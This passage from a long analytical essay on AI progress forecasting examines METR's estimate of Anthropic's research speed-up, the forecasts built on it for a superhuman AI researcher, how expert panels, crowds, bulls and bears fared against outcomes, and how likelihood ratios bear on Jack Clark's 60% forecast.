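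Anthropic's August report showed a smaller acceleration than the company's private estimates did, which makes it less likely that Anthropic was exaggerating its speed while preparing to sell shares. The more serious worry is that METR had to rely on data the company chose to share, and an outsider would struggle to notice if an important measurement were missing.

### From a doubled pace to an automated researcher in 2027

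Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues turned it into a forecast. They first isolated the part of the speed-up that comes from AI, since only that part feeds back into AI research, and put it at 1.7. Two rough calculations give about the same figure. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's index result gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, and treating the causes as multiplicative gives 2^0.8 = 1.74.

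The figure is much less certain than this agreement suggests, because all of METR's uncertainty carries over to it. The table below keeps AI's share at 80%, treats the causes as multiplicative, and weights labor and computing power equally.

| Anthropic's pace compared with before | Part due to AI | Labor uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 (with other companies' models) | 1.31 | 1.7 |
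| 2 (METR's central figure) | 1.74 | 3.0 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 2.41 | 5.8 |

At the low end, AI's contribution would be close to what some informed people already expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. The case for much earlier dates therefore depends on the speed-up being at least as large as the central estimate.

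Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. Some methods refer to "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | SAR arrives | Main assumption or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
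| Extend self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff may overstate their gains |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | December 2027, or July if AI barely helped a year ago | Depends on how much AI was helping a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | The loop sustains itself through software alone |
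| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's figure | Median February 2027 | Keeps runs the model had called unlikely |

Most of these methods don't require the loop to strengthen. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste reaches SAR in 2027 if the recent pace continues. Showing that f is larger than g would not refute that forecast, so a bear also has to dispute the starting point or the claim that taste keeps improving at the recent rate.

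However, most of the methods behind these six similar dates start from METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace or from Anthropic's own reports about its staff and automation, so the dates are not independent evidence. If the company's progress has been closer to 1.3 times its old rate, several of the dates would move later together. Davidson's method gives a date in 2027 only if the condition that the bears dispute is met.

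The group acknowledges that its own model did badly. Less than three months earlier, the model's estimate of the chance of an AI-driven pace of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was less than 4%, even under Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive of the set. The group looked for the mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Such a surprising result is also a reason to suspect the measurement.

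The February 2027 date deserves extra caution because the group produced it by discarding every run that failed to match METR's figure, which left only runs with unusual settings. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The date also moves later when the group requires runs to match a pace of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, because runs that match both accelerate less steeply.

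All the members forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, which is a stronger claim because such AI needs skills that research on AI doesn't test. They also calculated from METR's result that AI's effect on research is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

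### Tests of AI as a researcher

The assumption about research taste is the easiest to check against direct tests, which don't support it well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

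The agents failed because of poor judgment. According to Lee and Thompson, they couldn't tell when they had solved a problem adequately, and they didn't abandon approaches that weren't working. The same team repeated the work in September with newer models and got similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the standard was demanding because the researchers who rejected the agents' answers had rival answers of their own. Still, a researcher with median taste should know when to abandon a bad approach.

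Anthropic has evidence on the other side. Lee and Thompson describe a study in which the company looked at moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what to do instead. The rate at which Claude proposed something better than the researcher had done roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. But because the study only used cases in which the human was already wrong, it provides little evidence of how often Claude would have gone wrong where the human was right, and a good researcher needs to avoid both mistakes. The increase over time is more informative than the rate in any one year.

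The companies' automation figures look more dramatic than the results of either test. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from the data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly approach full automation by the end of that year.

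The date depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. If the share rises by the same number of points each month, it reaches 90% around the end of 2027. If the odds multiply at a constant rate, as they often do on tests, it reaches 90% by about February. Two measurements are too few to show which curve is right. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work the models had done, and the last tenth of that work could contain most of the decisions that matter. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, later than Lifland and colleagues' forecast for SAR.

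These findings are consistent with METR's estimate. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents working alone on open-ended questions, while METR's estimate covers a company whose staff use AI as an assistant and whose latest models aren't public. A person can supply the judgment and let the AI do the engineering, which would speed up research even if the AI had no judgment of its own. The findings do conflict with the step from that speedup to SAR. If judgment and other work that AI can't speed up take 40% of research time, the pace can never exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5 times normal, however fast everything else becomes. An AI-driven pace of 1.7 times normal would already be about two-thirds of that limit.

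A bull would answer that AI's research taste is improving too, and that METR saw no such ceiling approaching within a year. The second point would be more convincing if Anthropic had allowed METR to publish the analysis behind it.

### Slower readings elsewhere

Other measures show much less acceleration. OpenAI published its own data later in November and found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, on a metric similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones. Its staff still found AI very useful, and many of them were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day, so heavy use and high spending evidently don't guarantee a doubled pace. OpenAI's result is the most direct evidence against a strong feedback loop, because it comes from a company with similar tools and incentives.

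Epoch AI's capabilities index hasn't shown a doubling either. Between August 2025 and September 2026, its best score rose by about 16 points a year, barely above the rate since 2024. That score is the highest among released models from all companies, so Anthropic could have sped up without affecting it much. The two indexes also contain different tests. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version has more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's comes more from mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's version more closely because coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop.

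That is a fair reason to prefer it for forecasting SAR, but a weaker one for forecasting AI that does most expert work, since progress concentrated in coding could double without much change elsewhere. Calling progress "twice as fast" on either index also assumes that a point gained this year represents as much progress as one gained in 2024, and Lewis's objection to such scales applies here too.

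In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Ramez Naam asked why a supposedly powerful loop wasn't visible in the public data. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The October results discussed earlier weaken that reading, but not his point that agents had barely become more dependable on short tasks.

Part of the remaining disagreement arises because the estimates cover different periods. In September, Anthropic still wasn't publicly claiming a doubling. According to thezvi, its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, which is compatible with METR's figure of about 2 six weeks later. If AI's contribution rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, as one of Lifland and colleagues' scenarios assumes, an average over the whole year would be well below the latest measurement.

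Timing can't explain OpenAI's result, which came out after METR's. Anthropic may have used AI more effectively, in which case OpenAI should be able to catch up to its pace by copying what works. Or Anthropic may have started from an unusually slow period, as METR suggested was possible. Part of its doubling would then be a recovery that AI can't be expected to repeat.

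## Earlier forecasts compared with what happened

Forecasters who used much more cautious methods than the AI Futures Project have been as far off as its model was, and they have usually underestimated AI test scores. Enough predictions have now reached their target dates to compare the records of expert panels, prominent bulls and prominent bears.

### Expert panels were mostly too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By the time the institute published its review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the chance each group gave to the AI results that occurred on four of those questions.

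| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems for school students) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems scored at gold-medal level in the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of its six problems (Fortune, 2026).

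If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But a period of unexpectedly fast AI research would make all four more likely, so each group may have made one bad mistake rather than four. The chance of all four could then have been as high as each group's lowest forecast for any one outcome, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

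The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they weren't simply skeptical of technical progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to its *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025, the institute asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

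That miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out under the post that the set had only 15. Earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that. The panel's forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15 if it came from the same set.

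Todd also reports that most panelists expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, eight months later than it did. He forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but the best score had already reached 40% a year before that deadline. Todd sits on the panel and had argued publicly for a good chance of AGI by 2030, so he has an interest in showing that other people's forecasts were too slow. According to the institute's own reviews, forecasters also underestimated progress on every AI test the reviews cover.

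The largest miss was in mathematics. By Todd's account, the median researcher in AI Impacts's December 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A median of 2054 still implies some chance of much earlier success, about 4% by September 2026 if the yearly chance was constant.

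The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did somewhat better on an easier question, whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) put the median expert's probability at 60% by 2040, or about 6% in the first year if the annual chance is constant. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less. It also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. That bias should have made the predicted dates too early, but the date for mathematics was far too late.

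Whether the predicted events have technically happened depends on how the forecasts were worded. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says only that the problem "may finally have been resolved", and describes the paper as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. That forecast could still turn out right under the question's rules, even though the mathematics arrived much sooner than people expected.

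### Crowds that were close, or too fast

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to the public. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so most were far more bullish than the expert panels. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the actual results at the end of 2025.

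| Measure | Near the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
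| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted test scores well. Their largest error was on Cybench, where the actual odds of success were 2.8 times what they had predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, their predicted odds were 1.7 times the actual odds.

The forecasters did less well at predicting dangerous capabilities. In the survey, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", but it did. Many had reasoned correctly that models would struggle to invent new threats, but overlooked how much models could help people without expertise.

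Other crowds did worse on the same FrontierMath question. In February 2025, 15 forecasters at Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, and traders in a prediction market with the same title gave a 59% chance to a score above 50%. An OpenAI model had recently raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and people may have expected a similar jump. By late October, traders in a matching market gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%. The true score was between 40% and 45%, a range that traders had given a 12% chance in February and a 9% chance in October.

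So a writer can accurately quote the expert panel to show that everyone underestimates AI, or the February market to show hype, even though both forecasts were about the same test.

FrontierMath also changed after the 2025 forecasts. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Those forecasts were for scores on the uncorrected set, where an error in the official answer could make a correct solution count as wrong. Some of the rise to 94% in September may come from the corrections, though they are very unlikely to account for most of it.

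### How prominent bulls did

Daniel Kokotajlo probably has the best-known record among the bulls. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. In it, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training huge models that handle text and images, and AI assistants become popular in 2026. This described the industry's direction well, although assistants became popular sooner. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories, which has not happened on that scale. The scenario is famous largely because so much of it came true, and people rarely revisit the 2021 scenarios that failed.

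Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project formally graded the scenario and judged that events had moved at 70–90% of its pace. This means AI had covered about 11 to 14 months of the scenario in 16 months. At that pace, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months.

This is an impressive result for a scenario that many readers considered extreme, but the group graded its own predictions, and so far it has mostly graded the easier ones, about the months before AI takes over AI research in the story. The forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on what happens after that. The scenario also described the course of events the group thought most likely, which was faster than its median forecast, so progress slightly behind the scenario isn't necessarily slower than the group expected overall.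 *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd's forecasts were mostly too slow, despite his reputation as a bull. By his count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he gave and two were too slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the fast trend and the older one. The fast trend continued. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out to be too optimistic.

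**Company heads** have usually expected progress too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Nobody measures that share worldwide, but it should be unusually high at Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged there in May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction. Amodei was right that AI would soon write most of the code at a company like his, but the date he gave was too early.

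Todd suggests expecting six to eighteen months when a company head says six. Amodei's prediction roughly fits, because the eighteen months ended in September 2026. The rule works less well for vaguer predictions. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. He set no test for this, but the best agents of late 2025 could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it is hard to interpret his claim in a way that makes it true. Amodei's larger claim, that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, has another year left.

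Less prominent bulls also missed their deadlines. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He was wrong, but if the Navier–Stokes result stands, a different OpenAI model solved one about eight months after his deadline, while the median researcher in AI Impacts's survey was off by 28 years. A grade of "false" doesn't show the size of the error, and a forecast that is slightly too early can be a better guide than one whose date hasn't arrived yet.

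The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant such as Lean as competently as he could. His company did not achieve this, but within a year Claude was doing work of that kind on the Riemann hypothesis at Anthropic. People still dispute whether AGI exists, so a bull could have predicted the skill and the date correctly and still been wrong to call it AGI.

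### How prominent bears did

Ruthenis made several checkable predictions in *A Bear Case* in March 2025, including that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. GPT-5 came out that August with a time horizon of 3.6 hours, about 60 times GPT-4's. If GPT-4.5 was only subtly better than GPT-4, as he thought, nearly all of that gain came after GPT-4.5, and his prediction was wrong. His underlying claim was that a much larger pretraining run would bring little improvement. GPT-5 doesn't test that claim well, because he expected OpenAI to give the name to a combination of its existing products instead of a model trained with 100 times the computing power.

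Ruthenis, a bear, overestimated how quickly AI would progress on FrontierMath. He mostly expected AI to beat the test by the end of 2025, because he considered it "not that difficult", though he allowed that it might take years. The best score by the end of that year was 40.7%. He expected scores to rise without general ability rising too, so he could be surprised in either direction on a test without changing his mind about AGI.

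His view of agents was partly right. He thought stories of programmers becoming ten times as productive were greatly exaggerated, and METR's first developer trial supported this in 2025. But agents can now complete much longer tasks, which counts against his claim that they hadn't improved at staying on course since GPT-3.5. It is too early to judge his prediction that current methods would not produce autonomous "10x engineers".

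His forecast about discovery was poor. He expected reports of AI models producing innovations on their own to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026, such as on the unit distance problem.

Ruthenis wrote that his other predictions might fail if mathematics were solved, which he didn't expect longer reasoning to achieve. He never defined "solved", and mathematicians still have plenty of open problems, but AI has come much closer than he expected. Anyone who quotes his estimate of 5 to 15 years should mention that he said in advance what might invalidate it, and that much of this has happened. In a reply under the post, he gave about a 20% chance that companies could turn models' skill at short mathematics and coding puzzles into something capable of rapid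 self-improvement. He had expected the evidence to rule out every view but his own by the end of 2025, but it didn't.

Gary Marcus had a clear success with his prediction that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this correct, with AI perhaps able to pass one task, on reading comprehension. Marcus was clearly wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics, and Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

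The table below puts the main predictions together. Where a deadline has not passed, it gives the position so far.

| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Major open mathematics problem solved around 2054 (median) | Apparently September 2026 |
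| Expert panel | Late 2025 | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by end of 2030 | Reached within weeks |
| AI Digest respondents | Start of 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2025 | 65.7% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors | April 2025 | The events of *AI 2027* | 70–90% of its pace by August 2026 |
| Todd | August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
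| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| Musk | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any human by end of 2025 | Did not happen |
| McLau | Late 2024 | 60% chance of a Millennium Prize solution in 2025 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | GPT-5 a smaller step than GPT-4.5 | Wrong about the product |
| Ruthenis | March 2025 | FrontierMath beaten by end of 2025 | 40.7%, then 94% by September 2026 |
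| Ruthenis | March 2025 | Reports of autonomous AI innovation will prove misleading | Wrong in mathematics by July 2026 |
| Marcus | 2025 | No system solves more than four of the bet's tasks in 2025 | Correct |

### Revenue rose, but the economy barely changed

Bears correctly predicted that AI would not quickly transform the economy. Todd finds no large effects yet on economic output or employment. But he and most other forecasters had predicted this too, so it gives bears little advantage over bulls like him. It counts only against people who expected AI to disrupt the economy by now, including some AI Digest respondents who expected a shock to jobs and therefore a surge of public concern, neither of which happened.

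A small total effect can hide a larger one in particular jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with a year's experience or less now make up about 7% of new hires at 15 leading technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. Some panelists attribute the drop to AI and others to the wider economy, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell who is right.

Forecasters have underestimated revenue more consistently than any other economic measure. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July. The bullish AI Digest respondents had also underestimated revenue, by nearly half. Some had used an outdated starting figure, but that doesn't fully explain the error. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in the year, while threefold growth, the top of their usual range, would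 have given only $19 billion even from the correct starting figure.

These results are compatible, because $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American output. AI companies could double their sales several more times before the change stood out in national statistics. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, which counts against the view that progress on tests has no practical value. Revenue is much weaker evidence that AI can replace an expert, since people also pay for tools that help them do their own jobs.

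### How much a good record is worth

Bulls and bears answered the same questions in the AI Digest survey, and the results give little reason to trust either side more. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the others, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. The people with later dates did slightly better, by a margin small enough to be chance.

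Even if one side's forecasts had clearly been more accurate, that would have settled less of the debate about AGI than it might seem. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about what high test scores mean for progress towards AGI, so they could both forecast every score correctly and still disagree about AGI as much as before.

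In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI, so skill at short-term forecasting doesn't help much in judging those estimates. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still didn't beat the trend formula. For the next year or two of test scores, extending the current trend is therefore a better guide than asking a famous bull or bear, though it doesn't show what a score will mean for expert work.

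Better forecasters would face the same limit. AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the spring of 2025. This lead could easily be chance. But these systems' successes, too, have come on questions that resolve within months.

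In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030, and it reached 94% in about a fifth of that time. Nothing justifies shortening the expected wait for AGI by the same factor, which would move the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median from 2050 to 2031. The panel defines AGI as able to do the work of every desk occupation at a limited cost, and forecasters' errors on the wider economy have been smaller and less consistent than their errors on mathematics.

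Counting the miss on each test as a separate failure also exaggerates how often forecasters go wrong. Nearly all the recent misses happened because AI progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. A forecaster who didn't anticipate this would have predicted slower progress than occurred in programming, mathematics and time horizons.

The late dates keep getting earlier, which is a better reason to suspect that they are too late. AI Impacts's median forecast for when machines will beat people at every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio. If researchers used all the evidence they had, their next revision should be as likely to move the date later as earlier. Three moves in the same direction suggest that they react too slowly, although three is a very small number and different people answered each time. The moves also don't show how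 much earlier the date should be.

No forecast of AGI itself has been graded, except those that named a year that has already passed. One question still open from the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

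## How much evidence stands behind "60% within five years"

Readers can't tell from the number alone how much evidence a 60% forecast rests on. Jack Clark's forecast is a good one to examine because he published his reasons. In *Import AI 455*, a May issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) reviewed the public evidence that AI can do AI research and reluctantly concluded that there was about a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

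### What the number commits a forecaster to

If the yearly chance is constant, 60% over five years is about 17% a year. The chance of five uneventful years is 0.4, so the chance of one uneventful year is 0.4^(1/5), or 0.833. After one uneventful year, four remain before the deadline, and the forecast should fall to 1 − 0.833⁴, or 52%. A forecaster who still says 60% for the same deadline has become more bullish. If she says "60% within five years" again, she has moved the deadline a year later. That is consistent with a steady 17% a year, but she then has to explain why an uneventful year didn't lower her yearly figure.

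Clark gave 60% within 32 months, which is a bolder forecast than 60% within five years. At a constant rate, that is 29% a year, or 82% over five years. But he expected nothing in 2026 and gave 30% for 2027 "if you had to push me", which leaves 30 points for 2028. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, his forecast for the end of 2028 should drop to 0.30/0.70, or 43%, unless he has learned something else in the meantime.

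The essay defines the forecast event in two slightly different ways. At the start, it is a system that "could plausibly" build its successor alone, and near the end it is a frontier model that is able to train its successor. People could argue for years about what a system could plausibly have done if its owners had let it. Clark also expects a demonstration on a smaller, cheaper model within a year or two, and somebody may well announce that as the forecast event.

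### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first view is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. To use it, convert the starting probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Laplace's rule gave AGI a 6.6% chance within five years when each past year counted as a trial, and 14% when each doubling of computing power did. As odds, these are 0.070 and 0.166. A 60% forecast means odds of 1.5, which is about 21 times the first figure and about 9 times the second. To get from either starting point to 60%, everything known about current AI, taken together, would have to be that many times as probable if AGI is coming within five years as if it isn't.

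For Clark's 32 months, the same rule gives 3.6% or 8%, and the required ratios rise to about 40 and 17. He could reasonably start with a higher probability, because AI that can build its successor is a narrower target than AGI. But he gives no starting probability, so readers can't tell how strong his evidence needs to be to support his forecast.

Much of that evidence consists of scores that rose quickly on tests of research skills:

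| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (fixing real software bugs) | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing a paper's results from its code) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up the training code of a small model | 2.9 times faster, May 2025 | 52 times faster, April 2026 |

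A person would need four to eight hours to make that training code four times faster. On a harder test, PostTrainBench, agents fine-tune small models to do better on chosen benchmarks. The best agents scored 25–28% in April, compared with 51% for the versions the models' developers tuned.

Rising scores are strong evidence only against people who didn't expect them to rise. To illustrate with invented numbers, a bull might have given these results a 90% chance, a bear who thought AI was about to stall 15%, and Ruthenis, who expected scores to rise without any growth in general ability, 75%. The results would then be 6 times as likely on the bull's view as on the view that AI was about to stall, but only 1.2 times as likely as on Ruthenis's view. Starting from 6.6%, a ratio of 6 leads to 30%, while 1.2 leads to 8%.

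A forecaster who finds both bears equally believable should average their probabilities. The average is 45%, which gives a ratio of 2 and a forecast of 12%.

Clark also includes some evidence that pushes the forecast down. In 2016 the program AlphaGo startled go players with its 37th move in a game against a champion, and Clark thought it weakly bearish that ten years had passed without a more impressive machine insight. A team also tried one of Google's models on about 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. The model produced 13 solutions, only one of which the team found interesting. But Clark was writing in early May, before most of the year's results in mathematics, and both observations would carry less weight now.

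### Counting one cause several times

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each new fact adds evidence that the earlier ones didn't. If three facts are independent and each has a ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 27, which raises a starting probability of 6.6% to 66%. If all three are effects of a single cause that both views allow for, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability rises only to 17%.

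Most real cases fall in between. The ratio for a second fact should compare how probable that fact is under each view *given the first fact*. If the three ratios calculated this way are 3, 1.5 and 1.2, they multiply to 5.4 and the forecast comes to 28%.

Clark's tests overlap heavily. A computer can score all of them, and better coding agents would raise every score. He says he relies on the overall trend because any single benchmark has its own flaws. This helps when the flaws differ from test to test, since they tend to cancel out. But bears believe every test omits the same thing, such as deciding which research question is worth asking, and the overall trend can't correct for that.

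People who read several forecasts can also count the same evidence more than once. Naam points out that other famous charts of an approaching takeoff often use METR's concept and data. Someone who has seen the time-horizon chart, the *AI 2027* scenario and a later forecast built on both has seen less evidence than they might think.

Careful forecasters can also count the same evidence more than once. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, partly because of Claude Opus 4.6, which affected the forecast in three ways. It added a new point to the time-horizon chart, it helped persuade the group to assume a faster doubling time, and it impressed Daniel Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for full automation of coding from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that last change alone brings the date forward by log₂3 × 4,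 or about six months. Kokotajlo may have been judging how useful the model was in practice, which its time horizon doesn't measure. Even so, the forecast shouldn't give full weight to all three effects of the same model.

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of dating the Automated Coder gave him nearly the same answer "independently". The methods extrapolated time horizons, revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers). According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the agreement made him slightly more confident. It is some evidence, because revenue and test scores measure different things. But he had guessed the inputs to all three methods himself, so the results are less independent than if three people had each guessed the inputs to one. The group also acknowledged that its members might have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

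### Two routes to the event

Splitting a forecast by how the event could happen makes it easier to argue with. Either current methods are enough, with more resources and steady small improvements, or somebody has to find a new idea in time. The inputs below are invented to represent a typical bull and a typical bear.

| | Bull | Bear |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that current methods are enough | 70% | 15% |
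| Chance of the event within five years if they are | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of the event within five years if they aren't | 15% | 5% |

The bull's total is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.15, or about 60%. The bear's is 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 12%.

They disagree about all three inputs, but the first explains most of the gap between their forecasts. If the bull adopts only the bear's 15% for that input, his forecast falls from 60% to 25%, which closes nearly three-quarters of the gap. If the bear adopts only the bull's 70%, hers rises from 12% to 37%, which closes about half. The argument about whether data centers will arrive on time mostly concerns the second input, so resolving it would leave most of the disagreement in place.

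The split also shows how the bull should react if five years pass without the event. His chance that current methods are enough drops from 70% to 0.14/0.395, or 35%, so he would still think it fairly likely that the methods work and need longer. Clark, by contrast, thinks that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, this will have revealed "some fundamental deficiency" in the current approach that people will have to fix. That conclusion makes sense only if he is nearly certain that adequate methods would succeed by then, which would make his forecast almost entirely a judgment about whether current methods are adequate. If adequate methods have a 95% chance of succeeding by then and the other route has none, his 60% implies a 63% chance that current methods are enough, and a miss would cut that to 8%.

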